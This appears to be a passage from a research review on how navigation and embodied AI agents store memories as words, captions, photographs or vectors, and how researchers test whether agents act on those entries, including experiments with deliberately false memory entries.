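One test would use a maze with two identical rooms, only one of which contains a goal, out of sight from the doorway. The maze would need to have no skyline, and the agent should write about as many rows in one room as in the other, since a room with more rows receives more weight. The test should begin when the agent walks in from a corridor, because an agent that the simulator has just moved into a room has no information about which room it is in.

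If the read weight were split about evenly between the rows from the two rooms, the agent would be matching views. If most of it fell on rows from the room the agent was in, the rows and the key must contain something besides the current view, such as a trace of the route. An agent that split its reads evenly but never looked for the goal in the empty room would have to be telling the rooms apart in some other way, most likely through its LSTM state.

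## Is a memory written in words or labelled places easier to check?

MERLIN and the Neural Map store learned vectors, so finding out what they contain usually takes a decoder. Other agents store entries that a person can read directly. The robot in *ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) keeps a log of captions, each with a time and a position. The agent in *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) attaches notes to a floor map, and each note has a name, a description, some recorded facts and a position. Some agents in *VLN-MME* (2025) keep a graph of the places they have visited, written as sentences about which places connect. The agent in *3D-Mem* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) saves a selection of photographs.

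A readable entry can still be wrong or leave out what the agent needs, and the agent may act on something else. Researchers have measured errors and omissions fairly well but have seldom tested whether an agent acts on a particular entry.

### A memory made of single words

In *Semantic HELM*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023) gave a reinforcement learning agent a memory made of words. They used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned web images to give a picture and its matching text similar vectors. Before training the agent, they computed a CLIP vector for every word in a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the system computes the CLIP vector of the agent's view and picks the word or words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. A language model then compresses the words collected so far into one vector. The agent chooses its action from this vector and its current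 view, which a separate network processes. CLIP and the language model stay fixed during training, so reward doesn't affect which words a given view produces.

Reading the words exposed several faults. In Avalon, a 3D survival game, the best matches were often "screenshot" and "biome", which fit almost every frame. The researchers corrected this by placing each vocabulary word in a phrase such as "a screenshot of a…" before computing its vector. In later recordings, the naming step labelled an attacking bee's feelers "sword" and the dead bee "crab". The agent was moving at random in these recordings, so they show faults in the naming step but not why a trained agent makes mistakes. Such errors may have had little effect on the agent's score in this game, because the agent with the word memory did not score significantly better than one with no memory.

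Another fault appeared in a task that does require memory. The agent watches a stream of objects on a monitor and swipes left or right to show whether it has seen each one before. The system stored one word per view and gave some different objects the same word, such as "icon" or "tuber". Paischer and colleagues suspected that low image resolution was the cause, and found that sharper images of the same objects produced different words.

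A memory can also use the wrong words without hurting the agent's performance. In a grid maze, the agent had to remember whether it had seen a ball or a key at the start. Its memory recorded the ball as "miner" and the key as "narrow". The agent still learned the task quickly because the two objects consistently produced different words. But someone who searched this memory for "ball" would find nothing and might conclude that the agent had forgotten the ball. To learn what "miner" stands for, a person has to compare the words with the frames.

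Paischer and colleagues also tried a version that matched images to words arbitrarily, and it did much worse in this maze. They conclude that the meaning of the words matters. But "miner" and "narrow" have no obvious connection to a ball and a key either, so the arbitrary version may have done worse because it gave the two objects different words less reliably.

The words show what went into the memory, but the agent receives only the language model's vector. A reader can't tell whether that vector still distinguishes "miner" from "narrow" when the agent reaches the end of the corridor. One could replace "miner" with "narrow" in the memory and see whether the agent chooses the key, but the paper reports no such test.

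### From a video to a destination

ReMEmbR uses full captions, and its steps are readable almost all the way to the robot's movement:

1. Every three seconds, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, receives six video frames and writes a caption.
2. Another network turns the caption into a vector. The system stores this in a database with the time and the robot's position.
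3. When a user makes a request, a language model decides what to search for: a phrase, a position or a time. The database returns the closest entries.
4. The language model reads the captions, times and positions of these entries. It then answers or searches again, for up to three rounds.
5. If the user wants to go somewhere, the answer includes coordinates, and standard navigation software drives the robot there.

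The phrase search is a form of content-based addressing, but it returns a short list of whole entries instead of a blend, so a researcher can see exactly which entries the language model received.

Anwar and colleagues drove the robot around an office for 25 minutes and then gave it requests. The robot led a user to a shelf of chips, but when asked for the soda machine, it went to a water fountain. The captioning model had described the fountain in the log as a "silver machine", which explains the mistake. The researchers blame the small captioning model that ran on the robot. The caption is vague rather than false, so a reader who hadn't seen the fountain would not recognize it as an error.

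The researchers also tested the system on 210 questions about recordings from a robot on a university campus. The table gives the share of correct answers for three versions:

| Version | Under 2 minutes of video | 2 to 7 minutes | Over 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72% | 56% | 61% |
| Only one round of searching | 67% | 48% | 50% |
| One caption every 12 seconds | 54% | 50% | 38% |

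An answer about a place counts as correct if it is within 15 metres, and an answer about a time if it is within two minutes. The shortest videos last less than two minutes, so almost any sensible answer about a time counts as correct for them. On the longest videos, writing a quarter as many captions lowered the score by 23 points, although each caption was as readable as before.

Good entries are also of little use if the language model can't work with them. When Anwar and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the average error in position on the shortest videos rose from 5 metres to 160. They think the smaller model struggled with the arithmetic needed for times and positions.

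Mistaken entries are common in other systems too. *Imaginative World Modeling with Scene Graphs for Embodied Agent Navigation* (2025) lists false detections of objects among its agent's five most common causes of failure. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) automates the search for such errors by having a language model compare an agent's written memory with the true history of its route and score the memory from 0 to 1. Its categories of error include forgetting a landmark and confusing the order of visits. But a memory can score highly without mentioning every item, so this check catches contradictions better than omissions.

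### What a description leaves out

An accurate description may still lack the detail that the agent later needs. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking whether a coffee table would fit in front of an armchair. A scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them, may contain the armchair's size and position but does not directly record the empty floor, which a photograph shows.

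The 3D-Mem system chooses a small set of photographs that together show every object it has detected. Given a question or a target, a vision-language model reads the list of object names and picks the most relevant ones. The model then sees only the photographs that contain those objects, along with views towards unexplored areas, and decides where to go. Which photographs it sees therefore also depends on labels. If the detector misnames an object, the model may never see the photograph that shows it.

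To compare the two kinds of memory, Yang and colleagues replaced the photographs with cut-out pictures of single objects and left the rest of the system unchanged. On questions about unfamiliar homes, the system scored 47.2 out of 100 with the cut-outs and 52.6 with the photographs. The gap was widest for questions about where an object was (32.1 against 48.6). The cut-outs did slightly better on questions about an object's attributes (50.8 against 47.7).

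Written scene graphs did worse. Yang and colleagues quote earlier results in which GPT-4 scored about 34 with captions from a scene graph and 35.5 with no information about the home, so the captions did not improve its score, even though anyone could read them. These scores are not directly comparable with 3D-Mem's because the robots had explored without knowing the question.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, ran a more controlled comparison. A simulated robot first goes through a scripted series of events. Later it receives requests, such as fetching a particular mug, and has to answer or submit a complete plan without seeing anything new. It can't go back and look, so what it knows about the events must come from its memory. The researchers stored the same events in different forms and averaged the results over five ways of organising the memory:

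| What the agent could consult | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 6% |
| Text records | 39% |
| Text records and short image descriptions | 56% |
| Text records and long image descriptions | 60% |
| Text records and camera frames | 70% |
| Text records, camera frames and scene graphs | 75% |
| Facts written by hand for each task | 100% |

The text records did badly partly because the researchers left out colour and texture. The long descriptions were up to sixteen times as long as the short ones but added only four points. The advantage of frames also depended on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which produced most of these results, and GPT 5.6 Sol did better with frames than with the longest descriptions, but GLM 5.3 Flash did not.

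The result for the handwritten facts shows that words can express everything these tasks require. The difficulty is choosing what to write before the request arrives. For example, a note that a counter has several mugs doesn't help if the user later wants the orange one.

Photographs avoid much of this problem, but they tell a researcher less about the agent. Anyone can see a fountain, a door and a poster in a saved picture, but the picture doesn't show which of these the model used. A caption at least shows what the captioning model picked out. The system in *RAVEN* (2026) stores each frame's position and time, which people can read, alongside a visual vector, which they can't, so a search can match features that no caption would mention.

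Unlike captions, Semantic HELM's single words can't express how objects are arranged. But captions can get the arrangement wrong. When Paischer and colleagues tried a captioning model on their game images, it described a frog as being on top of a rock when the frog was beside it.

Readable entries do not always make an agent perform worse. Paischer and colleagues compared Semantic HELM with an earlier version that passed image vectors to the language model instead of words. They did about equally well on a set of 3D tasks, and Semantic HELM was better at recognising repeated objects. Both used a fixed memory, so the comparison doesn't show what a memory trained for the task could store. For example, MERLIN's training encourages its rows to encode how much reward lies ahead, which a caption of the same view would leave out. A researcher needs a decoder to read that information from the rows.

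### Does the agent act on its notes?

At each step, the model in *VLingNav* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to write out its reasoning. When it does, it also writes a summary of its surroundings. It receives this summary as input at later steps, along with visual features from earlier camera frames. A separate network computes the robot's path from one of the model's internal vectors rather than from the text, so the text can be sensible while the movement depends on something else.

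In a task where the robot had to find an object, it succeeded 15.4% of the time without either kind of memory, 18.8% with only the summaries, 45.2% with only the visual history, and 50.1% with both. The summaries help a little, but most of the benefit comes from the visual history, which is stored as features that a person can't read. The summaries also call for caution because the model learned to write them from another vision-language model's examples, and its training rewarded close imitation of their wording, whether or not the details were useful for moving.

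Some agents have to open memory entries explicitly, which makes their memory use easier to trace. In *NavProbe* (2026), the model sees an old photograph only after requesting it, so a log shows which ones it has seen. *RetroNav* (2026) tries to distinguish the experiences that influenced a decision from those the agent only examined. A log of opened entries isn't enough to tell these apart, but repeating the decision with an entry removed could show whether that entry had an influence.

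Removing the whole memory is easier in these systems than in MERLIN, because they can use pretrained models that need no retraining. Yang and colleagues gave 3D-Mem a series of targets to find in the same home. With GPT-4o, it found 69.1% of them, compared with 58.6% when the researchers cleared the memory after each target. The record of earlier searches therefore helped the agent, but the result doesn't show which photographs it needed.

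### Giving an agent false entries

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested whether false entries change what an agent does. Their world is a grid of 64 squares, each either ice or a hole. A program writes one sentence about each square, stating whether it is safe. The researchers then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice without updating the sentences. In the main test, this makes about nine of the 64 entries false. A language model then has to cross the grid. It receives both these entries and a complete, current list of the squares, so it could ignore the memory.

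GPT-4o fell into a hole in 28.0% of runs without the memory and in 74.4% with it. When the model first checked the entries against the current grid and discarded those it considered outdated, it fell in 31.6% of runs. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers used the correct answers to remove only the false entries. This raised the success rate by 18 to 24 percentage points in the two harder settings, so the false entries clearly affected the agent's movements. Newer models were less affected in the main test. With the memory, the share of runs in which the agent fell into a hole rose from 30.0% to 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.0% to 12.0% for Qwen3.6.

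Sun and Zhang report that GPT-4o sometimes stepped into a hole and died even after the false "safe" entry had been removed. A person who read only the corrected memory could not have predicted these deaths. Removing the false entries perfectly brought no measurable improvement over the model's own check. The study doesn't test an agent's own record of places it can no longer see, because a program wrote the entries and the whole grid was visible.

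Outside navigation, *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) corrupted the text that an agent used to answer questions about earlier conversations. When the answer appeared in several places and at least one copy was intact, the agent answered 79% of questions correctly if random text had replaced the other copies, but only 40% if those copies contained plausible wrong details. The model also wrote 112 notes marking content as corrupted in a run with random text, but only one in a run with wrong details. A person checking a robot's captions would probably have the same difficulty, since a plausible error doesn't stand out.

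Two other navigation experiments corrupted readable information other than a record of what the agent has seen. *Graph-MambaNav* (2026) randomised 30% of its agent's general knowledge of how objects are related, which came from a language model. Success at finding objects fell from 83.2% to 77.9%. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) replaced words in the route instructions with their opposites. Some models were much more sensitive to this than others, even when they sampled their past images in similar ways.

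There seem to be no experiments that edit one entry in a memory the robot wrote itself and measure the effect. Anwar and colleagues report none for ReMEmbR, although their soda machine case would suit one. An experimenter could change "silver machine" to "water fountain" in the caption and repeat the request. If the robot no longer went to the fountain, the caption had caused the mistake. *MOON* (2026) uses a similar paired design on visual memories. It takes trained navigation models that have left their route and removes the frames they have collected since, without changing the models.

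This precise edit is possible because the entry is in words. In MERLIN, a researcher can delete a row or copy in another, but nobody knows which numbers in a row to change so that it records a fountain instead of a soda machine. ReMEmbR writes a new caption every three seconds, so the researcher would have to correct every caption that describes the fountain, though the stored positions would make most of them easy to find.
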